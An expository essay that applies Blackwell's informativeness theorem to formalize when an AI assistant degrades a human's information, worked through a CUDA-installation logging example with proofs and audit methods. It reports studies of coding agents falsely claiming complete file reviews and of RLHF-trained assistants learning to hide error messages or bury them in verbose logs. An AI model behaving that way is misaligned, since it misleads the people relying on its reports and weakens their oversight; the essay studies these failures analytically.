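# Using Blackwell informativeness to formalize when an AI has degraded a human's information

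## What would it mean for an AI to reduce a human's information?

Blackwell informativeness compares two sources of information about an uncertain fact. The statistician David Blackwell developed it in papers published in 1951 and 1953. One source ranks at least as high as another if a person who consults it can do at least as well as with the other, whatever decision that person has to make. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to define when an AI assistant interferes with what a human observes. Under its definition, an assistant interferes if it gives the human a lower-ranked source than it could have given without doing the work any worse.

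People now learn much of what an AI has done from the AI itself. Coding agents, which carry out long programming tasks, usually finish with a written report. Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, observes that developers rarely follow each step, so the report often becomes their main account of what changed. These reports can be unreliable. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then compared their final responses with transcripts of what they had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agents left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the final response either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

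A developer who relies on such a response is in a bad position, but we need some vocabulary to say whether the problem is missing information, a false belief or a bad decision.

### The logging example

Emmons and colleagues give a small example that can illustrate most of that vocabulary. An assistant has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards, on a remote machine where logging is off by default. The installation works half the time. The assistant can leave logging off, in which case the human sees nothing, or turn it on first, in which case the human sees a message of success or failure. The human then chooses whether to run an experiment that needs CUDA. The human gets +1 for running it if the installation worked, −2 for running it if the installation failed, and 0 for not running it.

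The *state* is the fact the human is uncertain about, which here is whether the installation worked. The human's *prior* is the probability they give each state before observing anything, here one half each. A *signal* is what the human observes, such as a success message, a failure message or a blank screen. An *information structure* is a table that gives the probability of each signal in each state. (Blackwell called such a table an "experiment", which is unrelated to the experiment the human may run.) After seeing a signal, the human uses Bayes' rule to compute a *posterior*, the updated probability of each state. A *decision problem* is a set of available actions with a payoff for each action in each state.

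The value of an information structure in a decision problem is the expected payoff of the best action after each signal, averaged over the signals. The best action is the one with the highest expected payoff under the posterior, as *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) describes. If the human assigns probability *p* to the installation having worked, running the experiment has an expected payoff of *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2, which is positive only when *p* exceeds two thirds.

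Without a log, *p* stays at one half and running the experiment would give −0.5 on average, so the human does not run it and gets 0. With a perfect log, the human runs the experiment only in the half of cases where the installation worked, getting 1 in those cases and 0 in the rest. The average is 0.5, so the log is worth 0.5.

Logs can also be imperfect. The table below adds two noisy ones, each equally reliable in both states.

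| Log | Chance of a success message if it worked | Chance of a success message if it failed | Posterior after a success message | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 80% reliable | 80% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 60% reliable | 60% | 40% | 0.6 | 0 |
| None | no message | no message | 0.5 (the prior) | 0 |

With the 80% log, the probability the human assigns to success goes to 0.8 half the time and to 0.2 the other half, which averages to the prior of 0.5. QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* shows that the average posterior equals the prior for every information structure, so a signal cannot shift beliefs in a predictable direction. A better log spreads the posteriors further apart around the same average.

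### Why information cannot hurt a single ideal decision maker

No row of the table falls below 0, the payoff without a log, because the human can ignore the log and act as they would have without it. The best plan with a log therefore cannot be worse than the best plan without one.

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces versions of the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Write P(s) for the prior probability of state s, P(x|s) for the probability of signal x in that state, and u(a,s) for the payoff of action a. Then

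Σₓ maxₐ Σₛ P(s) P(x|s) u(a,s) ≥ maxₐ Σₓ Σₛ P(s) P(x|s) u(a,s).

On the left, the human picks the best action for each signal, while on the right they pick one action for all signals. Choosing separately can't lower the payoff, since the human can still pick the same action every time. The right-hand side is the payoff of deciding without the signal, because the probabilities of the signals in any state add up to 1. The two sides are equal when some single action is best after every signal. This happens with the 60% log, where even a success message leaves *p* below two thirds, so the human never runs the experiment.

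The guarantee holds on average. Learning cannot make a person "foreseeably worse off" (Neth, *Rational Aversion to Information*), but it can still lead to a loss in a particular case. With the 80% log, one time in ten the installation fails and the log still shows a success message. The human then loses 2, which they would have kept without the log. The log is still worth having because four times in ten it leads the human to a gain of 1.

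Good's result also holds only if reading the signal takes no money, time or effort, and the human chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Neth's main point is that the human must also be certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. Someone who thinks they might misread the evidence can have good reason to refuse it, even when it is free.

Neth notes that the argument also fails when one person decides whether *someone else* should learn something, a restriction that matters a great deal for AI assistants. Suppose the assistant has watched the installation fail, cannot tell the human, and controls only whether the human gets the 80% log. The human takes messages at face value. Showing the log then has a 20% chance of giving a false success message, which would lead to a loss of 2, so the assistant expects a payoff of −0.4 from showing it and 0 from withholding it. The human,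 who knows less, would have asked for the log.

### Assistance games

In the logging example, the assistant decides whether a log exists. Emmons and colleagues study such choices in an *assistance game*, a model in which a human and an AI assistant share one payoff, whose details only the human knows at the start. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, but also gives a programming example in which the unknown details could be the tests that the finished code should pass. The assistant has to infer them from what the human does. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses a minimal version of the model. In each round, the human observes their own current preference, the assistant observes only the human's action and responds,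 and both receive the same reward.

In these versions, the human can see everything, but the assistant doesn't know the human's goal. Emmons and colleagues work with a *partially observable* assistance game, where each party receives its own, possibly incomplete, observations of the world, so the assistant can interfere with what the human observes. Because the two share a payoff, the assistant has no separate interest that would be served by hiding information from the human. In the logging example, the best joint plan is for the assistant to switch logging on, which earns the pair 0.5 instead of 0.

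Other ways of training an assistant can produce the opposite behaviour in a very similar setting. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an assistant's attempts at a task and training favours the attempts they prefer. The assistant in the paper's example also installs software, and it can discard error messages so that they don't appear in the log. If the people giving feedback take a log without errors as a good sign, the assistant learns to hide errors.

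### Lost information, false beliefs and worse decisions

We would ordinarily say that the assistant that hides its errors has withheld information from the human, deceived them and harmed them. The logging example lets us distinguish these three things.

Suppose the screen is blank whether or not the installation worked. The signal then carries no information, however the human interprets it. A human who knows that logging is off still puts the chance of success at one half, leaves the experiment alone and gets 0. A second human assumes that any error would have appeared, so they take the blank screen to mean a 90% chance of success. They expect 0.7 from running the experiment but get −0.5 on average. Lang and colleagues define *overestimation error* as the amount by which a human's believed payoff exceeds the true one. When the installation has failed, the second human's error is 0.7 − (−2)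 = 2.7. Both humans had the same information structure, but the second had a false belief about why the screen was blank.

Emmons and colleagues use the word "interference" instead of "deception" because interference doesn't have to create false beliefs. They prove that a human who knows the assistant's policy (its whole rule for choosing actions) can still form calibrated beliefs when the assistant interferes, so that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Interference leaves this human more uncertain but not mistaken, whereas definitions of deception usually require a mistake. The survey *AI Deception* (2025), for instance, counts behaviour as deceptive when it induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes that benefit the system, regardless of whether the system has intentions.

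A human can also form a false belief without any loss of information. Suppose the assistant swaps the two messages, so that "success" appears exactly when the installation failed. A human who knows about the swap has a perfect log and earns 0.5, but one who doesn't know runs the experiment exactly when the installation failed and averages −1. The swapped log is still as informative as the honest one in the Blackwell ranking. As QuantEcon explains, two information structures that produce the same distribution of posteriors lead every Bayesian decision maker to the same decisions, however different the signals look. A test of informativeness will therefore miss some lies, so detecting false reports also requires a check on honesty. Tosato's agents suggest how lost information and false belief can occur together. If an agent claims a complete review whether or not it read the files, a wary reader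 learns nothing from the claim, and a trusting reader forms a false belief when the files went unread.

Losing information does not always lead to worse decisions. If the assistant replaces the 60% log with a blank screen, the human loses information but no payoff, because they would not have run the experiment in either case. If a failed run instead loses 1 rather than 2, running the experiment has an expected payoff of 2*p* − 1, which is positive after a success message from the 60% log. The same replacement then lowers the human's average payoff by 0.1.

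### Word counts, accuracy and the choice of baseline

The amount of output an assistant shows is a poor measure of how much information the human gets. A log that prints "installed" after a success and stays blank after a failure is as informative as one that prints a message either way, provided the human knows the rule. In a second example from Lang and colleagues, the assistant clutters the output with overly verbose logs. An ideal reader loses nothing when a thousand routine lines surround an error message, but a real reader may never find the error.

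*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion" (statements that are technically true but mislead through framing or emphasis). These labels are useful for describing a report, but they don't determine whether it reduces the reader's information either. For an omission, that depends on when the assistant omits things. If it stays silent after every failure and only after failures, a reader who knows this can infer the failure from the silence.

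Saying that an AI *reduced* a human's information also requires a baseline. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, a podcast interview with Filan, Emmons recalled a thought experiment about a phone book. An AI that does nothing leaves a person knowing less than an AI that reads the phone book aloud, but few would call the idle one deceptive. Lang and colleagues use the policy that would best serve the human's real interests as their baseline. Emmons and colleagues compare an action with another that has the same effects on the world and on the immediate payoff. This seems better for isolating information because it keeps the quality of the assistant's work out of the comparison.

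Measuring how often the human can correctly say whether the installation worked seems better than counting words, but it can give the same score to two logs when only one is useful in the original decision problem. Suppose log A is correct 75% of the time, whether the installation succeeded or failed, while log B never shows an error after a success and shows one after only half the failures. A human who gives the likelier answer each time is right 75% of the time with either log. With log A, a success message raises *p* to 0.75, and the log is worth 0.125. With log B, a screen without errors raises *p* to exactly two thirds, where running the experiment has an expected payoff of zero, so the log is worth 0.

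A single question can also miss a loss entirely. If the assistant deletes the line that gives the cause of a failure, the human can still answer "did it work?" perfectly but no longer has the information they would need to fix the failure. Measuring payoffs in a single decision problem doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the problem chosen. The 60% log was worth nothing at one set of stakes and 0.1 at another. Blackwell's comparison covers every decision problem, so we don't have to choose one.

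## When is one source at least as good as another for every decision?

By Blackwell's theorem, one source is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when someone who has the first could produce the second by adding noise to the first. Whether such noise exists depends only on the two information structures, so a short calculation can determine this without comparing the sources on each of infinitely many decision problems.

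### Adding noise to a log

Suppose the installation log is right 90% of the time, whether or not the installation worked. The human doesn't read the log but gets a one-word summary of it from the assistant, "success" or "failure". The summary contradicts the log 10% of the time, regardless of what the log shows and whether the installation worked.

The summary is right if the log is right and the assistant repeats it correctly (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or if the log is wrong and a slip by the assistant undoes the error (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so it is right 82% of the time. The payoffs are the same as before: +1 for a run that works, −2 for a run that fails, and 0 for no run. A success message from the log raises *p* to 0.9, where running the experiment has an expected payoff of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. That message appears half the time, so the log is worth 0.35. A success message from the summary also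 appears half the time but raises *p* only to 0.82, where running has an expected payoff of 0.46, so the summary is worth 0.23.

The summary is a *garbling* of the log, meaning that someone could produce it from the log by adding noise, without knowing the state. Write L(x|s) for the probability that the log shows message x in state s, M(y|s) for the probability that the summary is y in that state, and G(y|x) for the probability that the noise turns x into y. Then M is a garbling of L if some table G satisfies

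M(y|s) = Σₓ G(y|x) L(x|s) for every state s and every summary y.

To find the probability that the summary is y in a given state, we multiply the probability of each possible log message in that state by the chance that the noise turns it into y, then add the results. If the installation worked, the summary is "success" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it failed, the summary is "success" with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

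The sum is a matrix product, and the order of the factors depends on the layout of the tables. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) gives each state a row, so the noise table goes on the right (M = LG). *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives each state a column, so the noise table goes on the left.

The noise G(y|x) may depend on the log's message but not on the state. Emmons and colleagues build the same requirement into their definition, so that a person can add the noise without knowing the state. Suppose instead that the assistant tests the installation itself and corrects half of the log's mistakes. Its summary is then right 95% of the time, but nobody could produce it from the log alone, because which messages the assistant changes depends on whether the installation worked.

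"Noise" also includes changes that involve no randomness. If an assistant merges "installed" and "installed with warnings" into a single word, it garbles the log, and the table G for that garbling contains only zeros and ones.

Whether one source is a garbling of another depends only on their tables of probabilities, not on how the messages were produced. Suppose a monitor checks the machine without reading the log and is right 82% of the time. Its table is identical to the summary's, so it is also a garbling of the log. A human who already has the log gains nothing from the summary, but does gain from the monitor, because the monitor's errors are independent of the log's. In the logging problem, the log and the monitor together are worth 0.351, slightly more than the log's 0.35, because the human now holds back when the monitor contradicts a success message. Börgers therefore distinguishes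 the claim that one source is more informative than another from the claim that it makes the other redundant.

### The theorem

For any two information structures L and M about the same states, the following conditions are equivalent:

1. M is a garbling of L.
2. Whatever the prior, the available actions and the payoffs, a person who chooses optimally does at least as well on average with L as with M.
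3. L spreads posteriors at least as widely as M. More exactly, for every convex function φ, the average of φ(posterior) is at least as high with L as with M.

The full result took a few years to prove. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman's method of comparing sources by the combinations of expected losses a statistician can achieve with each. He proved that a garbling of a source never lets the statistician achieve a combination that the source itself does not. The converse is that a source which never does better than another must be a garbling of it. Blackwell could prove this only for two states, and he listed the general case as unsolved. Sherman and Stein then proved it for sources with finitely many signals. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof and removed that restriction.

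### Why a garbling can never be better

This half of the theorem can be proved by imitation alone. Suppose the human has the log and wants to do at least as well as someone who has the summary. The human can read the log, roll a ten-sided die, flip the message if the die shows a one, and then do whatever the other person would do on receiving the resulting message. In each state, the human then takes each action with the same probability as the other person, so their expected payoffs are equal for every prior and every table of payoffs. The best plan for using the log is at least as good as this one.

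In symbols, let β(a|y) be the probability that someone with the summary takes action a after the word y. The imitator takes action a after log message x with probability α(a|x) = Σᵧ β(a|y) G(y|x). Averaging over the log's messages in state s gives

Σₓ α(a|x) L(x|s) = Σᵧ β(a|y) Σₓ G(y|x) L(x|s) = Σᵧ β(a|y) M(y|s),

which is the probability that the person with the summary takes action a in that state.

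In the logging problem, the imitator runs the experiment after 82% of the installations that worked and 18% of those that failed, which earns 0.5 × 0.82 − 0.5 × 2 × 0.18 = 0.23. If they follow the log without rolling the die, they run it after 90% and 10% respectively, and earn 0.35. Imitation guarantees a minimum payoff from the log, but it is not a sensible way to use it.

People usually have other evidence, such as the machine's memory use. Blackwell showed in 1951 that the log remains at least as good as the summary when the human adds the same further source to each, provided that this source is independent of both once the state is fixed. Otherwise, the ranking can reverse. For example, an encrypted status message on its own is a garbling of any log, because it carries no information without the key, but it may be better than the log for a human who has the key.

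### Why a source that is never better must be a garbling

The converse is harder because it starts from a fact about payoffs and has to end with a table of noise. A useful halfway point is the *action pattern* of a plan, the probability π(a|s) that a person following it takes action a in state s. The expected payoff of any plan is

Σₛ Σₐ P(s) u(a,s) π(a|s),

so a source affects a person's payoff only through the patterns it makes available.

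Suppose first that, for every set of actions, someone with the log can produce every pattern that someone with the summary can. Let the actions be announcing "success" and announcing "failure". Someone with the summary can repeat the word they receive, which produces the summary's own table, M. By assumption, someone with the log can produce M too. Their plan gives the probability of announcing each word y after each log message x. These probabilities form a noise table G that produces M from L, so they satisfy the garbling equation. Demuynck (2026), in *Informativeness and Blackwell's theorem*, draws this step as a diagram of maps between states, signals and actions. De Oliveira (2018), in *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams*, used such diagrams to simplify the proof.

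It remains to show that the log makes all those patterns available if it is at least as good for every decision. Suppose it doesn't, and some pattern π′ is available with the summary but not with the log. A pattern is a list of numbers, one for each action in each state, so we can treat it as a point in space. The patterns available with the log form a convex set, because a person can toss a coin to decide between two plans and so reach any point on the line between their patterns. The set is also closed and bounded. A flat surface, or *hyperplane*, can always separate such a set from a point outside it, which means that there are numbers u(a,s) for which

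Σₛ Σₐ u(a,s) π′(a|s) > Σₛ Σₐ u(a,s) π(a|s)

for every pattern π available with the log. Now read u(a,s) as the payoff of action a in state s, and give every state the same prior probability. In this decision problem, the summary allows a higher expected payoff than any use of the log. That contradicts the assumption that the log is at least as good for every decision, so the missing pattern can't exist.

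The proof uses "every decision" when it turns the separating numbers into payoffs. Those numbers depend on where the missing pattern lies, so we can't know in advance which decision problem will expose it. If we knew only that the log was at least as good for decisions about running experiments, the problem that exposed the gap might be about something else.

Someone with only the summary cannot imitate the log, and a graph shows why. We can plot each plan as a point, with the chance of announcing "success" if the installation worked on the horizontal axis and the chance of announcing it if the installation failed on the vertical axis. The plans available with the summary fill a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (0.82, 0.18), (1, 1) and (0.18, 0.82). Repeating the log's message gives the point (0.9, 0.1), which lies outside. The horizontal coordinate exceeds the vertical one by at most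 0.64 inside the parallelogram, but by 0.8 at the log's point, so a line where the difference is 0.7 separates them. This line corresponds to a bet that pays 1 for announcing success correctly, loses 1 for announcing it wrongly, and pays nothing for announcing failure. If the installation is equally likely to have worked or failed, the best expected payoff from this bet is 0.4 with the log and 0.32 with the summary.

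Börgers gives a different proof, adapted from a 1954 book by Blackwell and Girshick, that uses a game between two players. The first player sets a loss for acting on each word of the summary in each state, trying to make a noisy copy of the log do worse than the summary. The second chooses the noise. If the log is at least as good as the summary for every decision, the second player can keep the noisy copy from doing worse once they know the losses. By the theory of zero-sum games, there is then a single noise table that works against all possible losses. If the noisy copy still differed from the summary, some word would be more likely in some state than it is with the summary, and the first player could make the noisy copy do worse by attaching the only loss to that word in that state. No choice of losses can do this, so each word must have the same probability in each state under the noisy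 copy as under the summary.

These proofs assume a finite number of signals, so they don't directly cover readings on a continuous scale. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) covers that case with the same two ideas, treating the signals themselves as the available actions and separating a missing pattern from the available ones.

### How noise pulls posteriors together

The third condition concerns what the human comes to believe. Let V(*p*) be the expected payoff of the best action when the human believes with probability *p* that the installation worked. In the logging problem, V(*p*) is the larger of 0 and 3*p* − 2, so its graph is flat up to *p* = 2/3 and then rises. In any decision problem with two states, each action's expected payoff is a straight line in *p*, and V(*p*) is the height of the highest line at *p*. V is therefore convex, meaning its graph can bend upwards but never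 downwards. The value of a source is the average of V over the posteriors it produces.

Adding noise averages the posteriors. When the summary is "success", there is a 90% chance that the log showed success, which would give its reader a posterior of 0.9, and a 10% chance that it showed failure, which would give a posterior of 0.1. The average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is the posterior of someone who sees only the summary. Because V is convex, its value at the average posterior is never higher than the average of its values at the separate posteriors (Jensen's inequality). Here V(0.82) is 0.46, while the reader of the log can expect 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.63 in the same cases. The reader of the log does better because they can choose a different action for each log result, while the human with the summary has to choose one action for both.

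Statisticians call the log's posteriors a *mean-preserving spread* of the summary's, because they have the same average and lie further apart. The two sources can also be compared by how much uncertainty they leave. According to QuantEcon, the statistician Morris DeGroot counted any concave function of the posterior (one that may bend downwards but never upwards) as a measure of uncertainty. Shannon entropy is the best-known example. The human starts with 1 bit of entropy about the installation and is left with an average of 0.47 bits after reading the log, or 0.68 after reading the summary. Adding noise to a source can't reduce the average uncertainty it leaves on any such measure. But to conclude that one source is a garbling of another, we need to know that it leaves at least as much average uncertainty on every such measure, so comparing entropy alone is not enough.

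The condition is much easier to check when there are only two states. Any convex function can then be approximated to any accuracy by adding a straight line to functions that are flat up to some threshold and then rise steadily. The straight line makes no difference because its average is the same under both sources. Each of the other functions corresponds to a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to run the experiment, with the threshold as the break-even probability. A source that is at least as good for all such choices is therefore at least as good for every decision. If each source also has only two signals, Blackwell's 1951 paper shows that it is enough to compare their lowest and highest posteriors. The log is at least as good as the summary for every decision because its lowest posterior is lower (0.1 versus 0.18) and its highest is higher (0.9 versus 0.82).

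With more than two states, yes-or-no choices may not be enough, and restricting the range of decisions can produce a different ordering. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) identifies which of these other orderings have their own counterpart to garbling, a rule for turning one distribution of posteriors into another. They are the orderings that come from a class of functions containing the pointwise maximum of any two of its members. Blackwell's ordering is the case where the class contains all convex functions.

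### Why the prior doesn't matter

The posteriors and values in these calculations depend on the prior, but the ranking of the log and the summary doesn't. Suppose 80% of installations work rather than 50%. In the logging problem, the log is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.68, still more than the summary's 0.584.

The ranking doesn't depend on the prior, because the garbling equation contains only the probability of each signal in each state, not the probabilities of the states themselves. The same follows from the payoff formula, where the prior and the payoffs appear only as the product P(s)u(a,s). Doubling the odds of failure therefore has the same effect on the human's choice as doubling every payoff that applies when the installation has failed, so comparing two sources for all possible payoffs also covers every prior.

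Rauh and colleagues note that one fixed prior is therefore enough, as long as it gives every state some chance. A difference between two sources in a state the human considers impossible would not affect their expected payoff. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (Perez-Richet, 2017) fixes both the prior and the set of actions, and proves the theorem by varying only the payoffs.

To establish that the summary is a garbling of the log, an auditor needs to know how often each message appears after successes and after failures, but not how common failures are or what the human expected.

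### Finding the noise from the tables

In the example so far, we knew how the assistant produced the summary. Suppose an auditor has only the two tables, one for a log that is right 90% of the time and one for a summary that is right 82% of the time. Let *g* be the unknown chance that a success message in the log becomes "success" in the summary, and *h* the chance that a failure message becomes "success". The garbling equation gives one condition for each state:

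0.9*g* + 0.1*h* = 0.82 (if the installation worked)

0.1*g* + 0.9*h* = 0.18 (if it failed)

Adding the two equations gives *g* + *h* = 1, and subtracting them gives *g* − *h* = 0.8. So *g* is 0.9 and *h* is 0.1, which recovers the 10% error rate. Both are valid probabilities, so the summary is a garbling of the log.

The same method shows that the log is not a garbling of the summary. The equations are now 0.82*g* + 0.18*h* = 0.9 and 0.18*g* + 0.82*h* = 0.1, and the only solution is *g* = 1.125 and *h* = −0.125. Neither value can be a probability, because both lie outside the range from 0 to 1. The posteriors also show this, because no average of 0.82 and 0.18 equals 0.9.

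In *Blackwell Boundaries*, Liu (2026) proves that this method works whenever the source to be garbled has as many signals as there are states and the signals' vectors of likelihood ratios are affinely independent. The equations then have exactly one solution, and the other source is a garbling of the first if and only if that solution has no negative entries.

When there are more signals than states, solving the equations may not settle the question. In an example adapted from QuantEcon, an installation log has three possible messages. If the installation worked, the log shows "success" 60% of the time, "unclear" 30% and "failure" 10%. If it failed, the chances of "success" and "failure" are swapped. The log is compared with a summary that is right 75% of the time. The auditor must find the chance that each log message becomes "success" in the summary, which gives three unknowns but only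 two equations. These have infinitely many solutions, but only one keeps all three chances between 0 and 1. In that solution, "success" and "failure" stay unchanged, and "unclear" becomes either one with equal probability.

In general, the auditor looks for non-negative numbers G(y|x) that add up to 1 for each log message x and satisfy the garbling equation for every state and every summary. These conditions are all linear, so this is a *linear program*, which existing software can solve quickly and reliably. The auditor only needs to know whether a solution exists, so there is nothing to maximise. The program has one unknown for each pair of log message and summary.

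If no solution exists, the software can return a separating hyperplane that proves it. As in the theorem, the hyperplane's coefficients are a table of payoffs, so they give the auditor a decision problem in which the supposedly worse source does better.

QuantEcon's code uses a slightly different method: it finds the noise table that brings the garbled source as close as possible to its target. When the source is the three-message log and the target is the summary, the remaining distance is about 0.000000005, which is zero apart from rounding. When the two are swapped, the smallest distance is 0.14. The difference is this clear because the tables are exact. When probabilities are estimated from data, small errors can make a true garbling appear to fail the test.

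### Strict rankings and ties

"At least as informative" allows for ties. One source is *strictly* more informative than another if the second is a garbling of the first but the first is not a garbling of the second, as with the log and the summary. By the theorem, the log is then never worse than the summary and is better for at least one decision, though not necessarily the one the human faces. The table below varies the loss from running the experiment after a failed installation. The odds that the installation succeeded are still even.

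| Loss from a failed run | Probability needed to justify running | Average payoff with the log | Average payoff with the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

When the loss is 0.1, the human runs the experiment whatever either source shows, and when it is 10, they don't run it with either source. The human earns more with the log than with the summary only if the probability needed to justify running the experiment lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Even so, an assistant that replaces the log with the summary has given the human a strictly less informative source in all four rows.

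Two sources tie when each is a garbling of the other, as with the honest log and the one whose two messages are swapped.

Whether two sources are equally informative can also depend on how finely we describe the states. Suppose the assistant deletes the causes of failures from an otherwise perfect log. If the only states are "worked" and "failed", the shortened log is as informative as the full one. If we split "failed" into one state for each cause, such as a full disk or a missing driver, the full log is strictly more informative. An auditor can therefore detect this loss only if the list of states distinguishes the causes.

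To compare two sources, the auditor therefore runs the linear program in both directions. A solution in only one direction means one source ranks strictly above the other, and solutions in both mean they tie. If neither direction has a solution, each source is better than the other for some decision, so Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank them.

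## When can two sources not be ranked?

Two sources are *incomparable* if neither is a garbling of the other. Mathematicians call an ordering *partial* if it leaves some pairs unranked.

### Two error reports with opposite faults

Suppose the human can have one of two error reports about the installation. Report P is the earlier log B, which shows an error after half the failures and never after a success. Report Q shows an error after every failure and after half the successes. As before, half of all installations work, and running the experiment after a success is worth 1.

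With P, an error proves that the installation failed, but the absence of an error only raises *p* to two thirds. With Q, the absence of an error proves that the installation worked, but an error only lowers *p* to one third.

If a failed run loses 2, P is worth 0, because a two-thirds chance of success only breaks even. With Q, a quarter of cases show no error, and the human can safely run the experiment in those cases, which earns 0.25.

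If a failed run loses only 0.5, running is worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds one third. With P, the human now runs the experiment unless an error appears. No error appears three quarters of the time, and running then has an expected payoff of 0.5, so the average is 0.375. With Q, the human still earns an average of 0.25 from the cases without an error, and running after an error has an expected payoff of 0. They could also average 0.25 by always running the experiment without a report.

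| Loss from a failed run | Average payoff with no report | With P | With Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.4375 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

P is better when the loss from a failed run is between 0 and 1, because the human would normally run the experiment and P sometimes shows that it is bound to fail. Q is better for any loss above 1, because the human then needs proof of success before running the experiment, and only Q can provide it.

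The garbling equations also show that P and Q cannot be ranked. Let *g* be the probability that noise leaves "no error" unchanged, and *h* the probability that it turns "error" into "no error". After a success, P always shows "no error" and Q shows it half the time, so producing Q from P requires *g* = 0.5. After a failure, P shows "no error" half the time and Q never does, so 0.5*g* + 0.5*h* must equal 0, which gives *h* = −0.5. Producing P from Q requires *h* = 0.5 and *g* = 1.5. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so neither source can be produced by adding noise to the other.

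Pairs that can't be ranked are common. In the earlier graph of plans, each source with two messages fills a parallelogram, and one source is at least as good as another if its parallelogram contains the other's. The area of a parallelogram is the difference between the chances of a given message in the two states. If we choose those chances uniformly at random, the average area is one third, so each source has a one-in-three chance of outranking the other, and the remaining third of pairs are unranked.

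If an assistant replaced P with Q, the human would lose the ability to prove some failures and gain the ability to prove some successes. Blackwell's ordering alone does not classify that change as a loss.

### Why counting bits does not settle the ranking

P and Q have about the same *mutual information* with the state, which is the average amount by which a signal reduces entropy, so this measure doesn't help us rank them. Both reduce the human's entropy from 1 bit to about 0.69, so each carries about 0.31 bits.

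Under other priors, P and Q carry different amounts of information, but the source with more bits can still be worse for the decision. Suppose 80% of installations work and a failed run loses 10. P then carries about 0.27 bits and Q about 0.17. With P, seeing no error raises *p* to 8/9, which is too low to justify running the experiment, so the human gets 0. With Q, the human runs it in the 40% of cases where success is certain and gets 0.4 on average.

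One source can carry at least as many bits as another under every prior and still not outrank it. Rauh and colleagues cite 1975 work by Körner and Marton on such sources and give their own example, in which the source with fewer bits leads to a higher reward.

We can translate their abstract example into a choice about the installation. With probability 1/4 the installation worked, with probability 3/8 it failed in a way the human can repair, and with probability 3/8 it failed beyond repair. The human can run the experiment, which has utility 1 if the installation worked, or attempt a repair, which has utility 1 if the failure is repairable. Each action has utility 0 otherwise.

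Two logs are available. Both show an error after two thirds of failures overall and never after a success. The *even log* shows an error after two thirds of repairable failures and two thirds of those beyond repair. The *uneven log* shows one after a third of repairable failures and all of those beyond repair.

The uneven log carries about 0.66 bits about the three states, compared with 0.31 for the even log, because it helps distinguish the two kinds of failure. With either log, the human does best by attempting a repair after an error and running the experiment otherwise. Successful installations contribute 1/4 to the average payoff in both cases. Repairs contribute another 1/4 with the even log, but only 1/8 with the uneven log, which misses most repairable failures. The average payoff is therefore 1/2 with the even log and 3/8 with the uneven log. Neither log can be a garbling of the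 other, because the even log gives the human a higher payoff here and the uneven log carries more bits.

Rauh and colleagues find this paradoxical. The even log's messages depend only on whether the installation worked, and the uneven log is equally informative about that. If a little noise were added to the even log, the uneven log would be strictly more informative about whether the installation worked. The uneven log still need not be at least as good for every decision, because a ranking based only on whether the installation worked covers only decisions whose payoffs depend on nothing else. The payoff of a repair also depends on the kind of failure, so the ranking doesn't apply to this choice.

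Their second result concerns *coarse-graining*, which means merging several states into one. Suppose that, whenever an installation fails, someone forgets which kind of failure it was, picks a kind at random, and uses the uneven log's error rate for that kind. The result is the even log. This procedure removes bits but raises the payoff from 3/8 to 1/2. The payoff can rise despite the added randomness because coarse-graining changes the state that determines the log's message, rather than adding noise to the message as a garbling does. A human who receives the uneven log can't turn it into the even log, because they don't know which repairable failures it missed. Coarse-graining amounts to installing a different log that happens to catch more of the failures the human can repair.

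### What two unranked sources have in common

Even when two sources are unranked, we can sometimes say how much information they share. Bertschinger and Rauh (*The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, 2014) explain that this is always possible with two states. Among the sources that rank at or below both, one is at least as informative as all the others, and among those that rank at or above both, one is the least informative. An ordering with both properties is called a *lattice*.

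The most informative source below both P and Q is a log that is right two thirds of the time, whether or not the installation worked. Its parallelogram is the overlap of the parallelograms of P and Q. The least informative source above both reveals the truth half the time and otherwise shows "unclear".

A human who has both P and Q gets exactly this second source if their errors are independent given the state. The installation worked if Q shows no error, and the installation failed if P shows an error. Otherwise, Q shows an error and P does not, which is equally likely after a success and a failure.

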